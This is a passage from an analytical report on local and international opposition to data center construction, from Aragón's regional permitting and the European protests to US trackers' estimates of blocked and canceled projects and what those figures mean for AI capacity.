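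Energy is part of the explanation. Jiménez Martínez and García Domínguez call Aragón a "semi-periphery," roughly a region that supplies energy to richer places, and they describe a long history of energy extraction and inequality between territories. Aragón has a lot of wind and solar power, and cheap, flat land between Madrid and Barcelona. The regional government has also offered tax breaks to Amazon, Microsoft and others, according to an earlier NPR report, *See how Big Tech is transforming Spain's landscape* (Sherlock, 2026). Amazon alone is putting up 30 data center buildings, according to its filings with the regional government.

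Aragón uses roughly 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of about 1.1 GW, so six 200 MW data center sites running at full power would double its consumption. Projections from 2025 showed Amazon's expansion alone using more electricity than the whole region then used.

Amazon's licensed water use is smaller than the protests might suggest. By 2025 the company had licenses for about 756,000 cubic meters a year at three new sites, an average of about 550,000 gallons a day. That is about a quarter of what the earlier 200 MW example would use with evaporative cooling. But the data centers' demand peaks in summer, when farmers in the drought-stricken region also need water.

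The regional government promotes the projects as a source of economic growth. According to Go Aragón's *Zaragoza Hosts Renmad DataCenters Meeting with 150 Industry Leaders*, Mar Paños, the government's director general of industrial promotion, said at the meeting that data center investment was pushing Aragón to the forefront of European technology. The article also cites a Basilio Paraíso Foundation forecast that investment will peak in 2028. Such an early peak suggests that much of the benefit will come from construction. In Georgia, building data centers employed about eight times as many people as running them, so Aragón's residents have good reason to ask how much the industry will benefit them in 2035.

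### How the region overrules a town

In most of the American disputes, a local council holds the deciding vote. In Aragón, the regional government can take the decision over by using a "plan of general interest," known by its Spanish initials as a PIGA. The process runs roughly like this:

- The regional government declares that a project is of general interest to Aragón.
- The developer submits a plan covering land use, roads, power and water.
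- The regional government gives the plan initial approval, then takes comments from the public and the town.
- It gives final approval, which prevails over the town's own zoning and can support the compulsory purchase of land.

A unit of the construction company ACS is using this process in La Puebla de Alfindén, a town near Zaragoza. It had a plan ready for initial approval in September 2025 (Serna Bardavío, Nasarre Navarro and colleagues, 2025, *PIGA Centro de Datos La Puebla de Alfindén*). The town can object during the comment period but can't veto the plan. Residents elsewhere in the region told Sherlock that the government had taken land against its owners' will for data centers and their infrastructure.

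Like West Virginia's law on certified data centers, Aragón's arrangement spares developers from negotiating with every town and leaves neighbors little reason to turn out for council meetings. Residents in Aragón have to put pressure on the regional government instead.

City politicians, too, can only ask the regional government for a moratorium. In November 2025, the left-wing group Zaragoza en Común's *Moción ZEC Centros de Datos* (2025) proposed that the city council of Zaragoza, the regional capital, urge the regional government to set one. The group based its proposal on a report about water and energy by the United Nations special rapporteur on the right to water.

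Cities do keep some control over taxes. A month later, the same group asked the city government for its position on exempting data centers from the municipal construction tax, according to Zaragoza city council minutes. Spanish law caps this tax at 4% of construction costs, and a council can waive up to 95% of it for projects it considers of special interest. The tax on a €500 million building would be €20 million at the maximum rate and €1 million after the largest waiver.

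Amazon's plans also face a lawsuit. A court can annul a plan without the town's or the region's agreement if the environmental review was inadequate. But a company may finish its buildings before the court rules.

Spain's national government could limit projects that Aragón wants. In September 2026, it was taking comments on a draft decree that would set energy, environmental and "digital sovereignty" requirements for data centers, according to a submission from FCQ (2026), a foundation that protects bearded vultures. The requirements would apply in every region, so Aragón couldn't attract projects by setting weaker ones.

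### The protests in Zaragoza and Huesca

On November 7, 2026, protesters marched through central Zaragoza to the seat of the regional government and demanded a moratorium, according to *El rechazo a los centros de datos colapsa Zaragoza* (Faci, 2026). *5.000 personas claman en Zaragoza* (Híjar, 2026), published by AraInfo, a local outlet sympathetic to the protesters, put the turnout at 5,000. Sympathetic outlets tend to overestimate crowds, and no police figure seems to be public.

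Even so, the movement in Zaragoza appears to be growing. AraInfo counted more than 2,000 people at an earlier march in the Torrero neighborhood (González Izagirre, 2026, *Colectivos sociales y ecologistas protestan en Zaragoza ante las grandes tecnológicas*). On September 30, protesters gathered outside a business meeting attended by Amazon, Microsoft and the investment firm Blackstone.

Many of the complaints are local. In late September, neighborhood groups used the centenary of the Pinares de Venecia, a pine wood in Zaragoza, to protest against Microsoft's planned server farm and new access to an amusement park (Faci, 2026, *El movimiento contra los centros de datos coge fuerza en Zaragoza*). The marchers in November chanted that they wanted a home, not a data center. Another of their slogans was that data centers create no jobs, pay no taxes and keep the resources. The first two claims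 are exaggerated, since a finished site employs some people and a tax break rarely covers everything a company owes.

In Huesca, a smaller city to the north, the environmental group Ecologistas en Acción and neighborhood associations held a rally on November 6. They want to form one large citizens' platform against Amazon's projects, according to El Diario de Huesca's *Una concentración en Huesca llama a oponerse a los centros de datos* (2026). Recreo Torralba's *La ciudadanía de Uesca ilumina la lucha contra los centros de datos* (2026) reports that later that month, residents acted as human placards while the city switched on its Christmas lights. Huesca's residents are trying to influence a government that sits in another city, which makes their campaign a useful test of whether protest can work under this system.

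### The European campaign

The marches in Aragón were part of Stop Dirty Data Centres, a campaign that called for protests across Europe on November 6 and 7. Climática's *David suma fuerzas frente a Goliat* (2026) counted just over 40 groups in the campaign on October 14. By the end of the month there were 80, including more than ten from Aragón, according to González Izagirre's *Aragón se planta contra los megacentros de datos* (2026). Turki and El Salto's *Rebelión ciudadana en varios países de Europa* (2026) gave two later counts.

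| Date of report | Groups | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| October 14 | More than 40 | 8 |
| October 31 | More than 80 | Not given |
| November 6 | About 100 | 15 |
| November 9 | More than 100 | 15 |

*Un grupo de manifestantes llevan a cabo medidas de protesta* (Democracy Now!, 2026) put the number of participating countries at 16. Spain was the center of the campaign, with about 20 of the 75 planned events (del Castillo, 2026, *España lidera la primera movilización europea contra los centros de datos*). Afterward, *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm* (Turki, 2026) described a dozen actions in European cities, so many of the 75 were probably small.

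The groups all demand an immediate moratorium on large data centers. Turki reports that they want construction to stop until there is a democratic way to decide which projects Europe needs. The campaign's appeal, Stop Dirty Data Centres' *Basta de centros de datos*, cites as reasons lost green space, noise, electricity bills, drought, lobbying, job losses from AI, young people's mental health, surveillance, war and mining. Some of its claims go beyond the evidence. For example, it states as fact that people near data centers suffer more respiratory disease, but there is little proof of that.

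According to the appeal, data centers also make Europe's housing shortage worse by taking grid connections that new homes need. This argument is much less common in the United States. It has some support. In 2022 the Greater London Authority warned that some housing developers in west London might have to wait until 2035 for enough power, partly because data centers had reserved so much of it.

#### Amsterdam and Berlin

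In Amsterdam, hundreds of protesters broke into a site on November 6 where Microsoft is building a data center. Some climbed onto the roof and set off colored smoke. Police arrested up to 200 people. Geef Tegengas, the group behind the protest, says the site will use as much electricity as all the city's households and delay the construction of 30,000 homes.

The comparison with households is easy to check. Amsterdam has roughly 480,000 households, and a Dutch household uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year:

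- 480,000 × 2,500 = 1.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year
- 1.2 billion ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 137,000 kilowatts, or 137 MW

A single large data center can easily use that much, so the claim is plausible. The figure of 30,000 homes is harder to verify, because a delay also depends on how fast the grid operator can add capacity.

Microsoft told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that it respected people's right to express their views peacefully but did not condone actions that broke the law or put people in danger. Activists face accusations of theft and property damage.

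In Berlin, only a small group protested outside two campuses in the Mariendorf district, run by NTT Data and Virtus, which will have more than 100 MW of computing capacity when finished. The operator had cancelled an open house planned for that afternoon, citing security. The next day, more than 130 people attended a conference in the city for opponents from across Germany. Their tactics ranged from working through council meetings to blockades and sabotage.

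Speakers at the conference also disagreed about whether Europe needs more data centers. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki that they are necessary for Europe's independence, but that builders should first work out what the AI is for. Max Schulze, who directs the Dutch digital rights group Leitmotiv, asked why anyone should build more when German data centers use only 35% of their capacity and Dutch ones about 30%. Those figures suggest that companies reserve far more capacity than they need, but the spare capacity may not suit AI, since older buildings may lack the power and cooling for racks of AI chips.

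#### The proposed EU law

The groups have a common target in the European Commission's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would create zones where authorities must finish permitting a data center within 12 months. Data centers in those zones would count as "strategic projects," which get faster environmental assessments. The EU has about 9 GW of data center capacity, less than a quarter of the American total, and its most ambitious goal is to triple its own capacity.

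Fabian Halfer, an urban researcher who joined the Berlin protest, fears that faster permits would hurt communities because planning is when they can influence a project. A 12-month deadline wouldn't necessarily hurt them, since it leaves room for a 90-day disclosure rule like Pima County's. But if officials spend most of the 12 months on confidential talks, residents will have even less time than they do now. Corporate Europe Observatory, a watchdog group, counted 367 recorded lobbying meetings on data center policy before the Commission published the proposal.

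#### A guide for opponents

AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, publishes *How to Resist Data Centers*, a guide with practical steps Europeans can take to learn about a planned data center nearby and deal with its possible effects. The American toolkits put more weight on model rules, but in places like Aragón, where a town can't refuse a project, information is often the most useful thing residents can get. Under EU law, anyone can ask a public authority for environmental information and normally get an answer within a month.

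### How four earlier disputes ended

Opponents abroad had won concessions well before the European campaign existed. In each dispute, the decision rested with someone other than the local council.

| Place | Who could stop the project | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Zeewolde, Netherlands | The national government, which owned part of the land | Meta withdrew, and the country restricted hyperscale sites |
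| Dublin, Ireland | The grid operator and the energy regulator | New connections stopped for about four years, then resumed under stricter rules |
| Santiago, Chile | The environmental authorities and a court | Google switched to cooling that uses little water |
| Canelones, Uruguay | The environment ministry | Google shrank the project and dropped water cooling |

#### Zeewolde

Meta wanted to build a data center on 166 hectares (410 acres) of farmland in Zeewolde, a town of about 23,000 people east of Amsterdam. The town council approved the zoning in December 2021. In March 2022, a local party that opposed the project won the council election, and the Dutch Senate asked the government not to sell Meta the state-owned part of the site. Meta paused its plans that month and dropped them in July 2022.

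Zeewolde's voters clearly opposed the data center, but the national government had additional power over the project because it owned land at the site. The government later barred new hyperscale data centers from all but two areas in the north of the country. The ban applies only to sites that cover more than 10 hectares and have a connection of at least 70 MW. A company can therefore avoid it by building on 10 hectares or less, even if the site uses much more than 70 MW. Some American size thresholds have the same weakness.

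#### Dublin

In Ireland, the shortage of power did more to stop data centers than protest did. Data centers used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. From 2021 the grid operator, EirGrid, effectively stopped offering new connections around Dublin because it feared blackouts.

Data centers continued to grow during the pause because companies that already had connection agreements could keep building and use more of the power they had reserved. In December 2025 the energy regulator replaced the pause with new rules. A new data center must now provide enough generation or battery storage to match its demand, and it must eventually cover 80% of its yearly use with new renewable power from Ireland. The rules face a lawsuit. They protect the grid better than a return to the old system would, but they may also lead companies to build gas plants on site, which would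 pollute the air nearby.

#### Santiago

Google's planned data center in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, would have drawn 169 liters of water a second, according to a 2024 post on the London School of Economics blog. That is 3.9 million gallons a day, well above the 2.3 million in the 200 MW example. The local group Mosacat campaigned against the project, and residents rejected it in a nonbinding local vote in 2019.

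Google changed its cooling plans, but the dispute continued. In early 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit and told the authorities to consider how climate change would affect the aquifer. Google then said it would restart the process with air cooling.

Mosacat founder Tania Rodríguez objected to losing water so that people in richer countries could "draw funny pictures on AI." Residents also halted a second Google project in nearby Quilicura, according to the Waging Nonviolence article *The data center fight is going global* (Rogers, 2026).

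#### Canelones

In Uruguay, opponents of a data center that Google planned in Canelones, near Montevideo, had to go to court in 2022 to learn that its cooling system would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day. A severe drought followed, and in 2023 Montevideo's tap water turned salty. Rogers reports that the project went ahead only after Google agreed to make it smaller and cool it without water.

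This result is good for people whose main concern was drinking water, but poor for anyone who wanted no data center at all. The same is true in Chile. In both countries the company conceded on water use, which was the easiest problem to fix with different equipment. Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) describes communities resisting projects in several other countries in the region, so more companies may have to decide whether to offer dry cooling from the start.

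### Britain and Australia

In Britain, national ministers can overrule local councils. In July 2025 Angela Rayner, then the housing minister, approved a data center near Iver, west of London, after the council had refused it. Two campaign groups, Foxglove and Global Action Plan, sued. In January 2026 the government conceded that it had made a mistake over the project's environmental effects and that the approval shouldn't stand. The developers can still seek approval, because the case was about how the minister reached the decision.

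One of those groups, Global Action Plan, is now petitioning the ministers for energy and technology to halt data center construction nationwide until they have dealt with climate and community concerns. In the petition, *Tell the Government to stop dirty data centres*, the group accuses the ministers of listening to technology lobbyists instead of residents.

Greenpeace is calling for a moratorium in Australia too, while groups such as Tomorrow Movement organize against large projects in Western Sydney, according to Rogers. The New South Wales state government decides on large data centers there, so a sympathetic local council can object to a project but can't refuse it. Residents in Aragón face much the same problem.

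### How far this is one movement

The groups share language and ideas. One group that protested in Zaragoza in September is called No es sequía, es saqueo ("It's not drought, it's pillage"), which was also the slogan of the campaign against Google in Uruguay. The Spanish group borrowed the phrase, though perhaps not directly from Uruguay, since it is common in Latin American water disputes. In Berlin, protest spokesperson Caro Weber told Turki that Germans were at the beginning of a movement "like the one we saw in the US."

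Ideas also spread between countries through news coverage. Aurora Gómez of the Spanish group Tu Nube Seca Mi Río ("Your Cloud Dries My River") says in an interview that foreign technology journalists quickly associate Aragón with resistance to data centers (Llorente, 2026, *Aurora Gómez*). Protesters elsewhere can read that coverage and copy a slogan or a legal argument without joining an organization.

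There is much less evidence of shared funding. Only 2% of grants for work on technology and society go toward technology's environmental impacts, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Funders' briefing*. The fund supports such work and wants other donors to do more, so it has a reason to stress the shortage. Still, grants on that scale are unlikely to explain opposition from thousands of people in Zaragoza.

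The reasons for opposition also differ. People in Aragón and Uruguay worried about water, the Irish grid operator about blackouts, and the occupiers in Amsterdam about housing and AI itself. One demonstrator quoted by Democracy Now! objected to technology companies' surveillance and their power over democracies. Dry cooling would satisfy many of the protesters in Uruguay, but it would not address that demonstrator's objections.

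The order of events is the best evidence that most opposition is local. The disputes in Zeewolde, Santiago and Canelones had produced results by the end of 2024, about two years before the first Europe-wide protest. Those campaigns won because a particular ministry, court or landowner had the power to refuse, and they didn't need an international organization. In the United States, too, national organizations mostly got involved after local residents did.

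The opposition is therefore better described as many local campaigns that learn from each other than as a single movement. Europe is partly an exception, because more than 100 groups there have agreed on a demand and a date. The Commission's proposal also gives them a reason to keep working together, since a group in Huesca and one in Berlin would face the same 12-month deadline. Opponents in Georgia can borrow the European groups' ideas, but they have no vote in the EU and would not be subject to the same law.

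## How much construction has been stopped

The trackers that try to measure how much construction opponents have stopped cover only the United States. In its first count, Data Center Watch found that $18 billion of projects had been blocked and $46 billion delayed over the two years to early 2025, for a total of $64 billion. Tract's $14 billion proposal in Arizona and the $24.7 billion Digital Gateway in Virginia made up about 60% of that total. Later totals are larger and include many more projects.

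| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Value | Average per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20 | $98 billion | $4.9 billion |
| All of 2025 | 48 | $156 billion | $3.3 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | 75 | $130 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 45 | $68 billion | $1.5 billion |

The first row comes from Data Center Watch's *125% Surge in Data Center Opposition*. The value for all of 2025 comes from the same group's *Data center opposition has consolidated*, which also gives a figure of $152 billion, and Fortune reported the number of projects. TechSpot reported the figures for the most recent quarter.

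### The drop in spring 2026

Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the number of projects fell by 40% and their value by 48%. Data Center Watch had called the first quarter a structural shift, not a cyclical spike. The drop makes that harder to believe, but the quarterly totals have always been erratic. The second quarter of 2025 accounts for $98 billion of that year's $156 billion, leaving $58 billion for the other three quarters combined. A single project as big as the Digital Gateway would have made up more than a third of the total for the second quarter of 2026.

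The number of projects more than doubled from the same quarter a year earlier, while their value fell by 31%. Opponents may now be fighting smaller projects, or the tracker may have become better at finding smaller projects.

Part of the drop may be seasonal. Many state legislatures meet in the first months of the year, and a pending bill can delay a project even if it never passes. Most sessions wind down in the second quarter.

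Another possible reason is that some local governments now act before anyone applies, as Santa Fe County did. If a moratorium keeps a developer from applying, there is no project to count, so a falling total could even reflect stronger opposition. But the local examples of early action in Data Center Watch's September briefing all date from mid-June to August, too late to explain much of a drop that began in April.

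Opponents may also have been losing interest or losing more often, though third-quarter data make this less likely. Data Center Watch doesn't appear to have published its figures for that quarter yet, but two other trackers have.

Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and ruled out four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*), which matches Data Center Watch's first total by coincidence. Heatmap, a news outlet that also runs a paid tracking service, found an even larger increase. The spring drop was therefore probably mostly ordinary variation after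 an unusually busy quarter.

### Where the $260 billion comes from

Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reported in October that cancellations had passed $260 billion for the year. Heatmap's paid service, Heatmap Pro, continuously surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media. It counts only projects that developers or officials canceled after sustained local opposition, not delayed ones. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reported at least $260 billion in 2026 cancellations on November 8, without naming a source.

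About $130 billion of the total came in the three months to September 30, more than in all of 2025. That leaves about $130 billion for the first half of the year. Data Center Watch's total for those six months is $198 billion, but that includes delayed projects.

Heatmap and Relae both count cancellations, so their totals are easier to compare, but Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's. They may have found different projects or valued the same ones differently. Relae's total since 2024 doesn't show which. Johnson gives it as $271 million, which can't be right if one quarter came to $64 billion. If the figure should be $271 billion, it is about the same as Heatmap's total for nine months of 2026.

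Counting projects avoids having to estimate their value. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) reports that Heatmap found two cancellations in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025. Fortune reported more than 20 in the first quarter of 2026. Data Center Watch counted 75 blocked or delayed projects in that quarter, so most of them were probably delayed rather than cancelled.

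Heatmap also found that about half of the projects that faced local opposition in 2026 were canceled. Data Center Watch had reported in 2025 that opponents blocked or delayed 66% of the protested projects it tracked that spring. Neither figure is a reliable estimate of a new group's chance of winning, because trackers rely heavily on local news, which is more likely to cover a protest that stops a project than one that fails.

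### What the totals leave out or count twice

The dollar values mostly reflect announced plans rather than committed money. A company can announce a campus before it has a customer, a loan or a grid connection. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, give the example of Data City, a 5 GW campus announced by Energy Abundance, which said the first 300 MW would open in 2026. They found little on the company's website except a contact button, and no sign of construction in satellite images. At $10 million per megawatt, Data City would be worth $50 billion. If a county refused a project like that, a tracker could add almost as much to its total as Data Center Watch recorded in the whole second quarter.

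Knuhtsen and colleagues say that most cancellations happen at this early stage, and that opposition often stops a speculative rezoning but rarely slows a well-funded project already under way. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts to technology companies and investors and has an interest in making rival data look carelessly compiled. But their point about announced values applies to any tracker that uses those values unchecked.

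Adding delays to cancellations also inflates the apparent loss, because a campus that opens six months late counts as much as one that never opens. Delays made up 72% of Data Center Watch's first total. They can include long regulatory reviews, temporary denials, lawsuits and redesigns to satisfy neighbors.

Duplicates are harder to spot. If a developer approaches three counties about a single campus and two refuse, a tracker could record two lost campuses even though the developer builds the full campus in the third county.

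Other errors make the totals too low. Heatmap says developers disclose the planned investment for only about 60% of projects, so some cancellations add nothing to the dollar figure. Assuming the other projects are worth as much on average would raise Heatmap's total from $260 billion to about $430 billion, which is probably too high because developers tend to publicize the cost of the biggest projects. Heatmap's figure also leaves out some projects stalled by state moratoriums, and no tracker can count sites that developers never proposed because they expected a fight.

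### When opposition is one cause among several

Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how hard it can be to identify the cause of a delay. Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure planned to power it with two separate gas plants. Each would emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter air rules apply. State regulators found that one plant could emit up to 521 tons. They also received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

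In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit much less. The fuel cells still needed gas from a new pipeline, which the state had refused to let cross its land. In May, federal regulators began a full review of the route. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver in the first half of 2027.

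Residents' comments contributed to the postponement, but the campus would have needed a pipeline even without objections. A tracker has to either count the whole project as delayed by opposition or leave it out.

### Projects that came back

Data Center Watch's first report lists six blocked projects. Two of them made up about 80% of the blocked value, and their developers had announced replacements by February 2025.

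- Three months after withdrawing its Arizona proposal, Tract announced a similar project near Buckeye's airport, this time after talking to the authorities and winning the mayor's support.
- DC Blox's smaller replacement near Richmond, which it announced three months after withdrawing the original, would cover 65,000 square feet, a third of the original's maximum size. It would stand on the same property but farther from homes, behind a self-storage facility.

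The Tract case shows how much the blocked total depends on counting rules. Data Center Watch treats a similar proposal on a nearby site as a new project, so the original $14 billion stays in the total. This rule is reasonable for measuring political risk, because Tract did lose its first site. But the resulting total is a poor measure of lost computing capacity, which could be almost none if Tract builds the replacement.

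DC Blox's replacement would put a smaller building farther from neighbors' homes, while Tract's move would mainly change which residents live near the campus. In both cases the evidence is only a new proposal, and DC Blox still needed approval for its site plan.

A refusal may not be final, even on the same site. Fairfax County's planning commission deferred Starwood's project indefinitely in November 2022. The company filed again in February 2024 and won initial approval that September. A 2023 count that listed the project as lost would have needed revision a year later.

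The first report contains nothing comparable for the other four projects, in Missouri, Indiana, Oregon and Fauquier County, Virginia. Their developers may have built elsewhere under another name, which would be hard to trace because so many projects use shell companies.

### What is being built

Construction has continued to grow despite the cancellations. Barkin and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected 33.8 GW in their top 20 states in 2027, about three-quarters of which was already under construction. Most of the 62.2 GW they expected nationwide in 2028 was not yet under construction. In September 2026 they had estimated that roughly 20 GW of planned capacity was in areas with local restrictions but that only 1.5 GW of it faced delay. Most of the rest either had legal protection or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause ended.

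Outsiders can't check the site-by-site judgments behind these forecasts, but other sources also show growth:

- Construction starts were still soaring in October 2026, according to Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring*.
- The real estate firm CBRE found record construction in the first half of 2026, according to Vincent (2026), in *CBRE*.
- A forecast cited by S&P Global had data centers' demand for utility power rising 28% in 2026, to 82.3 GW. That increase of about 18 GW is nearly four times what the 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used.

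*Data Center Backlash Comes to Texas* (Gaus, 2026), an economist's view from the construction industry, predicted in August that the backlash would cool the market. Strong construction starts in October don't contradict this prediction, because projects usually win approval well before they break ground.

The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI in 2026, according to Heatmap. That figure isn't directly comparable to the $260 billion for canceled projects, because it covers a single year and includes a large amount for chips, while developers would have spent the $260 billion over several years.

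### The dispute over 2026 openings

Many headlines in 2026 said that up to half of the year's new data centers would be late or never open, an estimate that came from the energy research firm Sightline Climate. The firm found plans for 140 projects worldwide totaling 16 GW, of which only 5 GW was under construction (Latitude Media, 2026). It expected delays for 30% to 50% of the projects because of limited power, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment (Hiar, *Data center construction delays grow*, 2026). It knew of only nine cancellations (Axios, *Global AI data center boom hits delays*, 2026).

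Knuhtsen and colleagues replied that two hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, Knuhtsen's group had changed its forecast for the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those they lease.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a delay. If a new company with no permits or equipment announces a campus that will open in 2026, Sightline may record a delay when it doesn't open. SemiAnalysis would not have expected it to open that year, so its forecast doesn't change. The SemiAnalysis approach makes more sense for estimating how much AI capacity will exist, provided its analysts are good at telling serious projects from speculative ones.

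Opposition could still reduce construction after 2026, despite the steady forecasts for that year. It can take more than four years to get from buying land to delivering a data center, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Many projects that towns refused in 2026 would have opened around 2030, so their loss can't appear in construction figures yet.

### What lost sites mean for AI

The dollar totals give only a rough idea of how much computing capacity is at stake. At $10 billion per gigawatt, a typical price for a building and its power equipment, Heatmap's $260 billion would represent 26 GW. At $30 billion per gigawatt, which also covers the computers, it would represent about 9 GW. Announcements use both kinds of price, so the actual capacity is probably between the two. Subtracting it from SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2028 would be a mistake, because the forecast already leaves out most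 speculative projects.

Losing a site reduces a company's AI capacity only if the company has more chips than its remaining sites can power. For example, a company with enough chips for 1,000 MW and enough sites with power for 1,200 MW could lose 200 MW of sites and still run all its chips.

- If a county refuses one 200 MW site, the company can still use all its chips.
- If a second county refuses another 200 MW site, the company has 200 MW of chips and nowhere to plug them in.
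- If the company can get only 800 MW of chips, it can lose both sites without losing any capacity.

Proposed sites are plentiful. Large customers have asked for more than 1,000 GW of grid connections in the United States, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, many times what anyone expects to build. Sites with permits, power and a realistic opening date are much scarcer. In the main US markets, only 1.4% of data center space was vacant in the first half of 2026, Vincent reported. Amazon's cloud business has sold most of its 2027 capacity and much of its 2028 capacity, excluding some services, according to DCD's *AWS capacity "largely" sold out in 2027, Amazon CEO claims*. A company that loses a site close to opening would therefore struggle to rent a replacement.

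Those figures show that finished capacity is scarce, but not why. A particular site could be limited by chips, transformers, electricians or loans. Morgan Stanley estimates that US developers could be 32 GW short of power by 2028, according to EconoTimes. Vincent (2026), in *Reports*, lists power, workers and community constraints together as limits on an industry that is still growing quickly. If the grid can't serve a site until 2030, the company loses no computing capacity when a town delays the site from 2027 to 2029.

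Opposition can also make the other shortages worse. A company that can't get a grid connection may decide to generate its own power, as Oracle did in New Mexico. It then needs an air permit and perhaps a pipeline, and opponents can challenge both. Lenders may also want proof that a project has its approvals before they pay for equipment that takes years to arrive.

Statewide pauses could have a much larger effect than local ones because they also stop projects that are nearly ready. Barkin and colleagues' forecast for 2028 includes about 18 GW in Texas. If all of it slipped by three months and openings were spread evenly over the year, roughly 4.5 GW would move into 2029, three times the delay they attributed to local restrictions nationwide. Before the election, they calculated that states where a candidate wanted a pause had about 30 GW planned for 2028. That figure is close to an upper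 limit on how much pauses could delay, since many of those projects already have their permits.

EconoTimes also cites an unsourced estimate that 10 to 15 GW of 2027 capacity was at risk of delay. That looks high next to SemiAnalysis's figures, in which only about 8.5 GW of the 2027 total had not started construction. The rest of the delayed capacity would have to come from sites already under construction.

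Even a temporary delay hurts AI companies. If 1 GW of capacity opens a year late, the company loses a year of its use, and chips it has already bought lose value as better ones come out. Training sites are easier to move because they can be far from users, but some sites that need to respond to users quickly have to be near cities, where the most neighbors live. Those sites can also be much smaller, like the 12 MW one in Marietta.
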